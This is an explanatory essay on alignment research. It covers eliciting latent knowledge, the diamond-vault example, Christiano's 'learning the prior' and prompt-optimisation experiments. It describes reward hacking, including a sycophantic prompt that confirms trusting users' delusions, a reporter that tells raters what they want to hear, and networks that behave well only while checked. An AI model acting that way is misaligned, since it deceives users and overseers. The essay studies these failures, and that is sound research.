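Back-translation seems to avoid the need for a rater, but it can reward a consistently wrong dictionary. The model translates a real Klingon sentence into English, then has to recover the original from its own English version, so any translation that preserves enough information to be reversed is rewarded. If the line about sharks eating sharks were missing, the shifted dictionary would turn Welsh into fluent, true English sentences and back again without error.

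Back-translation does work well when combined with real translations. Bathla (2026), in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, started with 1,000 sentence pairs for Odia and for Swahili, and interleaved training on those pairs with training on the model's own translations. For translation into these languages, this beat further training on untranslated text by 7.7 to 16.4 points on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic measure of translation quality. A thousand reliable pairs would rule out many wrong dictionaries, but no reliable pairs exist for Klingon.

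In a debate, one translator might say that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They could quote passages that use the word, but they would first have to agree on what the rest of each passage means, and the judge would then have to average weak evidence from many passages. The reward would favour the debater with the more striking quotations or the better memory for the corpus, who may not be the one who knows the language better.

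One reader of Christiano's proposal suggested that each debater write a complete dictionary, and that the judge decide which dictionary helps more with a randomly chosen passage. Christiano replied that repeating such debates throughout training would probably take too many resources, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a speaker knows. For example, someone with only a dictionary translates Spanish badly.

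Asking the model for its reasons rewards explanations that sound convincing. *Introduction to inaccessible information* gives the example of a model that correctly predicts Bob will refuse ice cream. The model predicts this because Bob refuses every third day, but "Bob refuses ice cream on cold days, and today is cold" sounds more likely. A rater would probably reward the false explanation. Similarly, a model could invent a history for "qapla" that a rater finds more persuasive than "it seems to fit".

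Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence such as "The researchers analysed this Klingon phrase and concluded that it means". Christiano pointed out that the completion would at best predict what human researchers would conclude. If the model understands Klingon better than they would, its answer will not reflect that extra understanding.

### Inaccessible information

Christiano uses the term "inaccessible information" for information that a model has but cannot be trained to report, because no check exists. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check also reports it correctly. For example, people can easily test a model's prediction of what Alice will say next by waiting to hear what she says. The model may predict well because it represents what she is thinking, but nobody can check its answer to "What is Alice thinking?"

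The boundary depends on who is available to check. A single bilingual speaker would make much of the Klingon knowledge accessible, and developers can often solve the problem for current models by hiring a specialist. Hiring a specialist stops working when a model learns something that no human knows, such as which business plans tend to succeed.

Suppose a model recommends a plan but can justify it only by intuition. A user who ignores the advice may lose out to competitors who follow it, but one who follows it can judge the model only by measured results. A model trained on those results may learn to improve the measurements even if everything else gets worse. Christiano compared this to a company that makes every decision by testing easily measured quantities. The company would let its code become unmaintainable and use up its customers' goodwill, because neither problem shows up in the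 tests.

### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with a vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to keep thieves out. Its predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. People rate the predicted footage, and the system looks for actions that lead to footage they like.

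Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. People would rate this footage highly. But to predict the footage correctly, the predictor would have to somehow represent the tampering, so the system already contains the information people need.

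The natural remedy is to train the system to answer questions by adding a second output, the reporter, which draws on the predictor's internal work. Developers train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it will answer honestly in harder cases. At least two policies are consistent with this training. An honest reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator, converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator instead reports what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

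| Case | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The thief visibly fails (used in training) | Yes | Yes |
| The thief visibly takes the diamond (used in training) | No | No |
| The thief takes it behind a faked camera image | No | Yes |

An honest reporter and a simulator of the human raters score equally on correctly labeled training cases, so scoring can't distinguish them. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If the raters mislabel 100 of 10,000 cases, an honest reporter that is always right is marked wrong on those 100, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and gets a full score. For Klingon, the simulator would give the translation that the raters expect, even if the model had worked out a better one.

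Better training data can rule out some simulators. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool the observers, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits one, and an observer who thinks of only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that copies this observer gives the wrong answer in training, but a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred gives the right one. Unlike an honest reporter, this second simulator would still miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.

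### Which policy is easier to learn?

Since the data may not distinguish the two policies, much depends on which one training tends to find. Training often favours simpler solutions, and honesty is arguably simpler. Christiano and colleagues point out that a human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas an honest reporter needs only to locate a few concepts, such as "diamond" and "room", in what the predictor already represents. Developers could strengthen this advantage by penalising complexity.

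They counter that the simulator's size depends only on how complicated people are, while the honest reporter's translation may grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the room as atoms or fields, it may take a long chain of definitions to get from its concepts to "diamond". If the predictor is strange enough, simulating a person is simpler than translating.

*Introduction to inaccessible information* gives a different reason to expect the simulator. A capable model can already predict which explanations people will find convincing, so it can use that ability to answer every question. To answer honestly, it needs an additional mechanism that puts its internal information into words. This weakens the argument for honesty for language models, which have already learned a great deal about how people reason by predicting human text, whereas a predictor that had learned only about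 vaults would have to build its model of people from scratch.

We can't tell from either argument what training will do in practice. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works in the worst case, so they rejected any method once they could describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also thought it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since directly translating what the predictor has worked out may be the most natural way to answer.

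Another reply is that developers can teach translation using languages people know. A model that learns to translate between English and Chinese, and to flag terms it is unsure of, may do the same for Klingon. This is plausible because much of the skill of translating does not depend on the languages involved. But good translations between known languages do not show which policy the model has learned. If it has learned to write what a fluent bilingual would write, and does so for Klingon too, the result is as good as honest reporting, but if it has learned to write what its raters will accept, it may translate Chinese perfectly and make up the Klingon. Experiments that train a stronger model on a weaker supervisor's labels test whether honest answers generalise beyond what the supervisor can check.

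### Checking translations without a bilingual speaker

Most research on translation without paired text uses languages that people can check. *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation* (2026), for example, takes its text from Europarl, a collection with matching sentences in many European languages, and ignores the matches during training. One experiment uses 100,000 Polish sentences and a small model that handles Polish poorly. Such experiments test how well a method works without paired training text, but Polish speakers can still check the translations.

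Solutions to old ciphers are also fairly easy to check. In 2026 GPT-6 Astra took six hours to crack a coded letter from 1809 to one of Napoleon's generals, according to The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026). Carter Church, the engineer who used the model, then consulted Satoshi Tomokiyo, who maintains a list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the solution. The letter had gone unread for two centuries, but its hidden text was in a language people know, so a wrong key would almost certainly have produced gibberish instead of two dozen lines about troop positions.

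The script of the ancient Indus civilisation gives a checker much less to work with. Its inscriptions are typically about five signs long, there is no bilingual text, and scholars do not know which language it records, if it records one at all. In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions with the help of Anthropic's Claude. They tested names in Old Tamil, Sanskrit and Munda against the seals and found that Tamil fitted best. As a control, they scrambled the signs and repeated the test. But National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a critic, Harsha Garlapati, ran Japanese through the same code and could also "read" a seal in Japanese. Words from too many languages can fit such short texts, so the method's match with Tamil does not establish that the inscriptions are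 in Tamil.

Researchers can add a check by tying messages to something people can see. Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, had one AI agent look at a picture and send a message of six invented symbols to another agent, which had to pick out the picture from ten. The team then trained a translator on these messages and English picture captions, without telling it which captions matched which messages. They tested the translations by comparing them with captions people had written for the same pictures.

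The translations' average BLEU score, which measures overlapping words and phrases out of 100, ranged from 6.1 to 9.2 depending on the game. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, and a comparison with Chinese scored 5.65. The translations usually captured the main object but missed details. This is good evidence that the translations carry information about the pictures, but weaker evidence about what the symbols mean. An agent might identify a giraffe by the texture of its coat, and the translation "a giraffe in a field" would still match the caption.

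Whale calls have no reference translations, so Paradise and colleagues proposed a test that needs only the English output. The translator handles each turn of a conversation separately. A language model then compares the translated turns in their original order with the same turns shuffled, and picks the order that makes more sense. A translator that invents each turn should score no better than chance, or 0.5, because nothing connects the invented turns. A higher score means the translation preserved something from the original conversation.

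They tried this with 15 language models on Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little training data, and on ten languages GPT-5 had constructed to be unlike human ones. Because English versions existed, they could compare the shuffle scores with ordinary accuracy scores. Across models, the correlation was 0.96 for Wikipedia and 0.78 for the constructed languages. For individual articles it was only 0.54, so the test is much better at ranking translators than at showing whether a single translation is accurate.

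It can also give good translations low scores and bad translations high ones. Paradise and colleagues note that a perfect translation of cows repeating "I'm here. Where are you?" would score about 0.5, because the order hardly matters. If every turn began with a rising number, a translator that got only the numbers right could get a perfect score. A translator that always confused great success with minor success would probably also keep most conversations in a sensible order.

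Researchers can test a translation with playback experiments, in which they play a call and watch how the animals respond. According to Atmos' *We Are One Step Closer to Understanding Whales. What Now?*, scientists at Project CETI, which studies sperm whales, hope to do this with artificial calls from a model called WhAM. If a call means "let's dive", whales that hear it should dive more often. But they might also dive if it meant "danger at the surface", so researchers would need more playbacks to tell the two meanings apart. Each playback risks disturbing the animals. In one experiment that Paradise and colleagues cite, male sperm whales broke off their feeding and resting dives when they heard killer whale calls.

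## Learning the prior, a proposal to let people judge what the data teach

The Klingon translator has learned lessons from its data that nobody can inspect. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) proposed a way to extract such lessons in a form that people can read. An algorithm would search for written lessons that people find plausible and that fit the data, and people would then apply them to new cases. Christiano hoped that this could solve the problem of inaccessible information. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (Barnes, 2021) restated the idea with a worked example and described it as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. The newer name reflects that models only imitate people, who do the generalising.

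### From a forecaster to a text

Christiano began with a forecasting problem. A planner has a set of past questions with known answers, D, and a set of questions about the coming years, D*. The usual approach is to train a network on D and run it on D*. But the coming years will differ from the past, and how the network extrapolates depends on details of its design and training that have little to do with what a sensible person would conclude.

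If both sets are small, the planner does not need machine learning, because a forecaster can read all of D, learn from it, and answer the questions in D*. If D is small but D* contains a million questions, the forecaster can answer a random sample of them, and the planner can train a network to imitate those answers and answer the rest. The remaining questions are of the same kind as those the network was trained on, and the forecaster has already done the riskier work of deciding what the past implies about the future.

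This stops working when D contains billions of examples, because no forecaster can read them all. Christiano's solution is to put a text, Z, between the data and the forecaster. Z might be a few pages of background material, with some methods for extrapolating trends, some assumptions about the world and estimates of important quantities. Someone who has never seen D can still judge how plausible Z is on its face, which Christiano calls Prior(Z). They can also take Z on faith and say how likely an answer y is to a question x, which is P(y | x, Z). The best text is the one that maximises

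log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z)

where the sum runs over every example in D. The first term favours lessons that people find believable, and the second favours lessons that would have helped people predict the known answers. Nobody has to think about more than one example at a time.

People could not make these judgements for billions of examples and every candidate text, so developers train models to imitate them. Barnes sets out the procedure in four steps:

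1. People judge how plausible some candidate texts are, and how likely some answers are if those texts are true. The developers train models to imitate both kinds of judgement.
2. A search algorithm uses these models to score candidates and looks for the text with the highest total.
3. As the search reaches new kinds of text, people judge samples of those as well, and the developers retrain the models. Otherwise the search could settle on a text that people would reject but that the models score wrongly.
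4. People use the winning text, Z*, to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. The developers train a final model on these answers and use it for the remaining questions.

Most people would struggle to put a number on how plausible a text is. Barnes suggested asking them which of two texts or answers is more likely, and fitting the models to those comparisons.

One reader, Charlie Steiner, worried that the imitating model might itself store facts about the data, so that Z would no longer contain everything that mattered. Christiano replied that training would not reward this, because the model is scored on predicting what a person would answer after reading Z, whether or not that answer is right. A fact about the data can therefore improve the score only if it is in Z.

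### The match with Bayes' rule

The objective is Bayes' rule written in logarithms, which turn the product of the prior odds and the likelihood ratios into a sum. The text with the highest total is therefore the one a person would find most probable after reading all of D, if the person's judgements are consistent and the examples are independent once Z is fixed.

The earlier example of 10,000 weak observations shows the advantage over debate. Each observation adds the logarithm of 1.001, about 0.001, to the score of the true hypothesis. Together they add about 10, which corresponds to the full odds of 22,000 to 1. A judge in a debate could not check each small contribution by inspection, but Z can contain the exact probabilities, and a person only has to apply them.

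However, the models that imitate people must be extremely accurate. If they overrate one text by 0.001 per example, the error adds up to a million over a billion examples, which is too large for people's sense of what is plausible to correct.

A search for the highest total finds a single best text, which can mislead. Suppose three descriptions of a dog breed are plausible, with probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%. The first implies that a certain photo shows a husky, and the other two imply that it doesn't. Anyone who relies only on the most probable description will call the dog a husky, although there is a 60% chance that it isn't one.

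Christiano intended Z to express uncertainty, for example by giving an epidemic's reproduction number (how many people each case infects on average) as equally likely to be anything from 2 to 3. Prior(Z) measures how far Z narrows what people believed beforehand. If they thought every value from 0 to 10 was equally likely, narrowing the range to 2 to 3 divides Prior(Z) by 10, and narrowing it to 2.4 to 2.5 divides it by 100. The narrower range therefore scores higher only if it makes the data more than ten times as likely as the wider one does. However, *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), a detailed and partly critical review, points out that the concrete versions of the proposal seem to describe a search for one best hypothesis.

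### Huskies on snow

In Barnes's example, a team has to label photos of dogs by breed. The labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guide. They have a set of labelled photos in which every husky happens to be standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. A network trained on the labelled set may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a picture mean "husky", because its prior doesn't particularly favour the dog over the snow.

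In this case Z is a guide to labelling. The example compares two candidates for Z and assumes that no other breed in the training photos stands on snow.

| | Snow guide | Sensible guide |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for huskies | Any photo with snow in it shows a husky | A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf |
| Fit to the training photos | Perfect | Perfect |
| Plausibility to people | Very low, because breeds differ in their bodies and not their backgrounds | High |
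| Label for a husky on grass | Wrong | Right |

The two guides fit the data equally well, so people choose the one they find more plausible, which is the sensible guide. The labellers then use it to label a sample of the new photos. The final network therefore learns the task from a training set that includes correctly labelled huskies on grass.

Mistakes in the data can change the result. If someone has labelled two greyhounds on snow as huskies, and labellers follow either guide with 99% confidence, they give each of these labels a probability of 1% under the sensible guide and 99% under the snow guide. Each mistake favours the snow guide by 99 to 1, and the two together favour it by 99 × 99, or 9,801 to 1. For the sensible guide to be chosen, people have to find it about 9,800 times more plausible than the snow guide.

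| Extra errors by the sensible guide | Plausibility advantage it needs at 90% confidence | Advantage it needs at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 2 | 81 | 9,801 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 9.5 billion |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | about 9 × 10^19 |

People may well find the snow guide 10,000 times less plausible, but hardly anyone could say whether the right figure is 10,000 or 10 billion. Large data sets also contain far more than ten mistakes. Any quirk that an implausible guide captures can outweigh human judgement.

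Making the labellers less confident does not solve the problem, because they then assign a slightly lower probability to every correct label. Over 1,000 correctly labelled photos, the combined probability of the labels is about 10^41 times lower under a guide that people follow with 90% confidence than under one that they follow with 99% confidence.

### Why the usual prior might be unsafe

Christiano argued that a neural network's usual prior is dangerous, as well as a source of errors such as mislabeling a husky. Here, a network's prior is whatever in its design and training makes it more likely to settle on some patterns than others. He argued that the prior matters for safety even if careful and careless developers all use the same kind of network, because a poor prior does more harm on questions whose answers people cannot check. A system that pursues simple, measurable goals never needs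 to answer those questions, so it could outcompete a system that has to answer them in order to help people.

Christiano uses a clumsy programming language to illustrate how a network with a poor prior might come to fit its data. Every character in this language has to appear ten times, so a 1,000-character program takes up 10,000. But suppose an interpreter for an ordinary language is only 100 characters long before repetition. It takes up 1,000 characters in the clumsy language, and the program can follow in ordinary form for another 1,000. The total is only 2,000, so a search for the shortest program will find the interpreter.

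Similarly, a network may fit its data most easily by first learning a better way of reasoning and then using it to make predictions. Christiano expected the simplest good reasoners to have goals. Many goals would lead a system to predict well while developers check its predictions, and some could lead to catastrophic behaviour once the checks stop. On AXRP, Barnes added that mistakes in the training data make this worse, because they favour a system that reasons about how people produced the data, much as labelling mistakes favour the human simulator.

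Christiano was unsure how serious these problems are in practice, but considered them huge obstacles in theory. If the diagnosis is right, a better prior would remove the advantage of learning one indirectly. The new prior would have to be about as good as any the network could learn for itself, or the advantage would remain.

It is less clear whether the proposal supplies such a prior, because it still relies on ordinary networks to imitate people and to search for Z. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, who objects that the scheme rewards a system for generalising as people do, but a power-seeking system could give the same answers for as long as that was useful. One reader of Christiano's essay asked how anyone could learn a safe prior by starting from one that might be malign.

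Christiano defended the imitation step by arguing that developers can draw as many samples as they like from the cases on which they will use the network, and that networks do well on cases like those they learned from. Daniel Kokotajlo and Evan Hubinger pointed out that the network could still fail in ways too rare to show up in a sample, and Christiano agreed that this approach guarantees only good average performance. He also accepted that an image classifier made this way would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with small changes chosen to cause an error. But developers can look for such failures only if they know what the right behaviour is, and Christiano thought they would not know this without Z.

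### Searching, competing and finding the words

A developer can train a network efficiently by using calculus to work out how to adjust each weight to improve the predictions. Calculus gives no such guidance for changing the words of a long text. Christiano suggested having people propose texts, or changes to the current one, and training a model to imitate their proposals. The search would then run over that model's compact internal representation instead of over the words. Even so, finding a good Z may be much harder than training a network directly on D, and few developers will use a method that needs far more computation than ordinary training.

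The results might also be worse, because someone who has read a few pages about forecasting will usually do less well than someone who has practised on the data for years. As Christiano acknowledged, the basic version therefore reaches human level only in a narrow sense, since the forecaster has only read the lessons and has not practised on the data.

Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. Barnes noted that even dog breeds are probably much easier to teach with examples than with descriptions. Diagrams would help with dogs because people are good at seeing, but it is much harder to imagine what would help with protein folding. On AXRP, Barnes said that writing down everything learned by AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, would be horribly inefficient, and that people would have no idea what the text meant.

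The search could also end with a text that amounts to "copy the output of this big neural network". Such a text is short and could fit the data perfectly, but people who follow it would again be trusting the network on new cases. Only the prior can exclude it, so people have to judge it very implausible, and they may not be able to judge it implausible enough. If the best readable guide makes 20 more errors than the network, each at 99% confidence, people must find the guide about 10^40 times more plausible than the instruction to copy the network. Barnes wanted a format in which any structure that people could extract from the network would score better than the instruction to copy it, but did not know how to design one.

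### A text too long to read

A person using Z will do better than one with a few pages of notes only if Z is much longer. Christiano imagined a library of facts and rules of thumb, perhaps trillions of words long. Someone reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about 7,600 years to read one trillion words. Christiano planned for people to read only small parts of Z, with help from amplification or debate. For example, two models could debate what to predict about a case if everything in Z were true, quoting only the relevant passages.

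A second model could produce any part of the library Z on request, so nobody would have to write it out in full. Christiano preferred to arrange Z as a tree, in which the model explains each complicated idea in terms of slightly simpler ones until it reaches something a person can read directly. The whole tree could be exponentially large, but the model would only explain one step at a time.

This works better for using Z than for judging it. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* observes, someone with a photo of a dog needs only the entries on dogs that look like it. But Prior(Z) depends on the entire library, and an implausible assumption could be anywhere in it. If the people judging Z rely on a debate, they face the problem of obfuscated arguments again. A library with one false assumption among a million reasonable ones could pass, even if both debaters suspected something was wrong.

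A library's plausibility is hard to estimate even when nobody is trying to deceive the judge. Taken literally, Prior(Z) is the probability that everything in Z is true. If Z consists of 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely, that probability is about 0.004%. If the statements are either all true or all false, it is 99%. The right figure depends on how the statements are related, and people can think through the relations between only a few statements at a time.

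In 2022 Irving, Shah and Hubinger examined whether many small judgements could be combined into a judgement of the whole. This would be easier if each statement depended on only a few others. Irving described a chain of sentences that goes from a husky being a large, fluffy dog to ripe tomatoes being red, with the meaning changing only slightly at each step. Nobody could divide such a chain into separate groups, and a single sentence may be closely related to a great many others.

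The probabilities of small groups of statements are not always enough to fix the probability of all of them together, though this had been another hope. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows that they fall short even for a roll of a four-sided die.

| Three statements about the number rolled | Chance that any one is true | Chance that any two are both true | Chance that all three are true |
|---|---|---|---|
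| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "1 or 4" | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| "1 or 2", "1 or 3", "2 or 3" | 50% | 25% | 0% |

A judge who checks statements only singly and in pairs cannot distinguish a set of statements that may well be true from one that contradicts itself, and a dishonest debater could exploit this. Checking larger groups has the same weakness. Irving replied to the review that if part of what a model knows is statistical, people will always need some simplifying assumption to understand it. Developers would then have to show that the error from this assumption is smaller than their safety margin, or restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret.

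### Does machine generalisation come back?

A reader, jon_crescent, asked whether a very long Z brings back the problem that Christiano set out to avoid. People can't use such a long text without help from models. If those models learned to use Z on the old data and then help people with new cases, the outcome again depends on how models generalise.

Christiano answered that developers should train the helpers on old and new cases together, or train separate helpers for each. He also doubted that a long Z could contain passages that nobody examines until the new cases arrive. The models that estimate Prior(Z) can consult every part of it. A passage that does not help explain the old data makes Z needlessly complicated, so training rewards these models for finding it and giving Z a lower prior.

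The reader jon_crescent asked why, in that case, the helpers should not consult the data directly instead of using Z. Christiano said that they would still have to decide what to conclude from the data, and that their conclusions would have to be at least as useful as what an ordinary network learns. The reader found this compelling but not decisive. Extracting the lessons once clearly saves work if they are much shorter than the data, but Z is less useful if they are not.

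By then Christiano expected Z to be about as large as the network, because the network's weights already condense the data and Z only has to be competitive with them. Christiano had moved away from the idea of a far larger text that a second model unpacks, apparently in part because of obfuscated arguments. But a competitive Z now seemed to need to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network". Christiano worried that this was really hard, and perhaps only a restatement of the original problem.

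### Networks with annotations

Barnes had described a version of Z that is a neural network with notes attached, such as "neuron 327 indicates the presence of dog ears". A search adjusts the weights and notes together to find a combination that people consider plausible and can use to predict the training labels. The search can begin with a network already trained on D, which will contain many useful features.

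An annotated network has the advantage that people can leave some parts unexplained. Barnes gave the example of a blind person who has to label photos. With only a text guide, they would have to go through the picture pixel by pixel to calculate where the edges are. With an annotated network, they could read that the detectors for a fluffy coat, pointed ears and a tail are active, and conclude that the photo probably shows a husky.

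The notes have to be true for this to help. Some false notes, such as one that describes a boat detector as an ear detector, would be easy to catch because people who trusted them would get the training labels wrong. But if a note describes the snow detector as a husky detector, people who trust it still get every training label right. To catch this error, they have to notice that the supposed husky detector has no connection to ears, tail or coat, and judge that structure implausible.

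Anyone could notice a misleading note in a network with a handful of detectors, but in one with a million annotated parts, it could be as hard to find as the false step in an obfuscated argument. Annotated networks do avoid the need to describe everything in words, and their notes are tied to parts that developers can test. For instance, developers could switch off the snow detector and see whether the husky detector still responds.

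This version closely resembles Microscope AI, a proposal by the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Developers would train a network, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. Barnes said the difference is that Olah's approach extracts something understandable after training, while imitative generalisation searches for something understandable from the start. Both depend on whether a network's knowledge has a form that people can understand. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if Z has to resemble the weights, the proposal may just amount to interpretability research. In 2021 Barnes said on AXRP that the direction seemed right, but that there was nothing yet that "actually seems like it would work".

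### Language models in place of people

Several teams have since built systems that search for readable hypotheses, mostly using a language model for the work that Christiano gave to people. Language models are good at suggesting ideas worth testing, which solves much of the search problem, but the prior has proved harder to reproduce.

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, kept ten written hypotheses at a time and had a language model revise each one after seeing the errors that hypothesis made. In one task, the examples were lists of four whole numbers, and the hidden rule labeled a list 1 if its sum was even. A single search without the method was right on 87.2% of test cases on average, and a vote among five separate searches was right on only 67.2%, because wrong rules outvoted the right one. The version of the method that gave more weight to hypotheses that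 fit the data reached 100%. It took about 16 times as long as a single search, and all the tasks were small and artificial, with 100 training examples each.

The prior plays a surprisingly small part in this method. The language model supplies the first hypotheses and the revisions, but the team left the prior out of the rule for accepting a revision because they had no practical way to calculate the probability the model assigned to a whole text. In their simpler version, a revision that makes two more errors on a batch of examples has a 1 in 361 chance of being accepted, and one that makes no more errors is always accepted. If the model suggested the snow guide, the method would accept it in place of the sensible guide without penalty.

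In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024), the language model has more influence. Each hypothesis is a short list of questions, often about five, such as whether a doctor's note describes an elderly patient. A simple formula turns the answers into a prediction. The method repeatedly drops one question, prompts the language model for a replacement using only part of the data, often half, and compares the old and new questions on the rest. The model sees some of the data because most of its proposals would otherwise be irrelevant, but not all of it, so that the remainder can be used to reject bad proposals.

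The prior affects the method through how often the model proposes each question. In the ideal case, if the model's prior makes wolf-like features 100 times more plausible than snow and both fit the data equally well, the method will spend 100 times as long on the wolf-like features. When a hospital's data scientists used the method to revise an existing model, clinicians found the result much easier to interpret and act on.

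Feng and colleagues also proved that with enough data the method settles on the most predictive questions, even if the language model's prior is poor. This result is reassuring when the data resemble the cases to come, but it does not help with the huskies. If every husky in the photos stands on snow, a question about snow is among the most predictive, and more photos of the same kind would never rule it out.

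Other systems use priors that are easier to calculate but further from human judgement. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, use a language model's perplexity as a prior over prompts, which steers a search towards prompts that sound natural for the task. But such a prior could still favour a rule that people would judge implausible, such as "huskies are the dogs on snow", because it is written in natural English.

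Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, wrote each hypothesis both in plain language and as a short program that a computer could check against the data. Their prior favours short descriptions. On 250 puzzles in which people had to work out a rule from examples, their system predicted human accuracy far better with five proposals at a time than an earlier system did with 500,000. This is good evidence that a language model can propose the kind of hypotheses people would think of. But judging plausibility by length would probably favour the snow guide, which is the shorter of the two.

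The same team reproduced a human weakness that matters for who should do the judging. People who see the numbers 30, 31 and 33 tend to decide the rule is "numbers around 30". They stick to this even after seeing 24, 21, 36 and 39, which suggest multiples of three. If 31 comes near the end instead, they settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. Christiano's objective would protect against this error when people judge the examples, because they judge each one separately and the sum is the same in any order. It would not protect against it when they judge Prior(Z), because they have to judge the whole text at once.

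## Attempts to write a model's learned patterns down

Learning the prior would search for a text that people find plausible and that fits the data. A simpler approach is to search only for instructions that make a model score well, and have people read them afterwards. Biddulph and Carroll tried this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026). They changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions a language model reads before each conversation. Reinforcement learning instead stores what a model learns in its weights, where nobody can read it.

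### Learning by rewriting instructions

Biddulph and Carroll used an existing search method called GEPA, which needs two language models. The executor does the task, and the optimiser rewrites the executor's instructions.

1. The developers write a first prompt.
2. The executor works through many training examples using that prompt, and a reward function scores its responses.
3. The optimiser reads the examples, responses and scores, and proposes a better prompt.
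4. The search keeps the prompts that score best and repeats from step 2.

They wanted to know whether the finished prompts would reveal reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the reward instead of doing what its developers want. They built three settings, each with a deliberate flaw.

| Setting | Task | What the flawed reward encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions | Answer multiple-choice questions, half of which come with a hint pointing to a wrong answer | Follow the hint if there is one, and otherwise answer correctly |
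| Targeted sycophancy | Reply to simulated users with mistaken or speculative ideas, using notes on how far each user trusts AI advice | Agree with the trusting users |
| Word chain | Build a chain such as "rock, roll, dice", then criticise it | Insist that every link is sound, because the grader reads the criticism |

In the sycophancy setting, one optimised prompt instructed the executor to check its notes on the user. If the user usually consulted professionals or checked facts, the executor should attribute the user's suspicion to stress or a trick of perception. If the user usually acted on advice without checking it, the executor should confirm the suspicion and cite hidden technology. Anyone reading this prompt can see what the reward encourages. Models trained on the same reward by reinforcement learning only sometimes acknowledged in their chain of thought that they did not believe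 the user's delusion, and very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting they were.

The results were similar in all three settings. A clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described it, while the written reasoning of models that hacked about as often mentioned it less consistently. However, Biddulph and Carroll chose tasks in which a model can exploit the reward without reasoning in writing, so the comparison favoured the prompts. In coding tasks, where an exploit usually takes planning, the chain of thought usually reveals it.

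A readable prompt is also easy to edit. A language model deleted only the instructions that exploited the reward. After the edits, the hacking rate generally fell and performance on the real task improved, while the score on the flawed reward fell. In the sycophancy setting, the edited prompt contained little more than advice to cite psychology and neuroscience and to recommend professional help. A person could do this editing by hand, because each search produces only one prompt.

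### What the prompts leave out

In two of the three settings, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or the search may have missed them because it makes fewer, larger changes than reinforcement learning does. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing the optimiser sample responses from a model that had learned the task by reinforcement learning. This helped even when they withheld that model's reasoning.

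That result is promising for pattern-based beliefs because the trained model only has to act on its pattern, not explain it. The optimiser guesses at an explanation, and the reward measures how well the executor does when it follows that guess. But a prompt that earns the same reward may describe a different strategy from the one the trained model uses.

The prompts also omitted habits that the executor already had. In an early version of the word-chain task, the user asked for an assessment "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor often wrote no criticism, even before the search began. The executor did this without being instructed to, so the optimised prompt did not necessarily contain such an instruction. Biddulph and Carroll fixed the problem by asking for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid.

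This gap is larger for knowledge than for bad habits. A language model has learned nearly everything it knows before the search starts, and a prompt can use that knowledge without stating any of it. For example, the prompt "answer as an experienced radiologist would" might improve a model's diagnoses, but an overseer who read it would learn nothing about tumours.

Some edited prompts still caused hacking, though less than before. One contained the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the executor copy the answer from a hint more often when the hint was a fake grading script. In the sycophancy setting, an instruction to use jargon such as "quantum" and "RFID" tended to make the executor support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Neither instruction tells the executor to cheat, so a person checking the prompt could easily leave it in.

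Christiano's proposal is partly protected against this because people, or models that imitate them, are supposed to apply the text. A person told to be a logic engine would probably not start copying answers. But the executor is an ordinary language model, and a phrase can trigger associations in it that no reader would expect.

Otherwise the two methods are closely related. The prompt corresponds to the text Z and the reward to how well Z fits the data, but prompt optimisation has no equivalent of Prior(Z). The optimiser tends to write sensible English, but no person judges plausibility during the search. With the husky photos, the search could settle on the rule about snow. A person could delete that rule afterwards, but the remaining prompt might contain nothing about how to recognise a husky. If human judgements of plausibility were part of the score, the score would have favoured the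 sensible guide during the search.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

People can also learn a pattern from examples without anyone describing it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero and tried to teach them to top chess players. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. It combines a search through possible moves with a neural network that judges positions.

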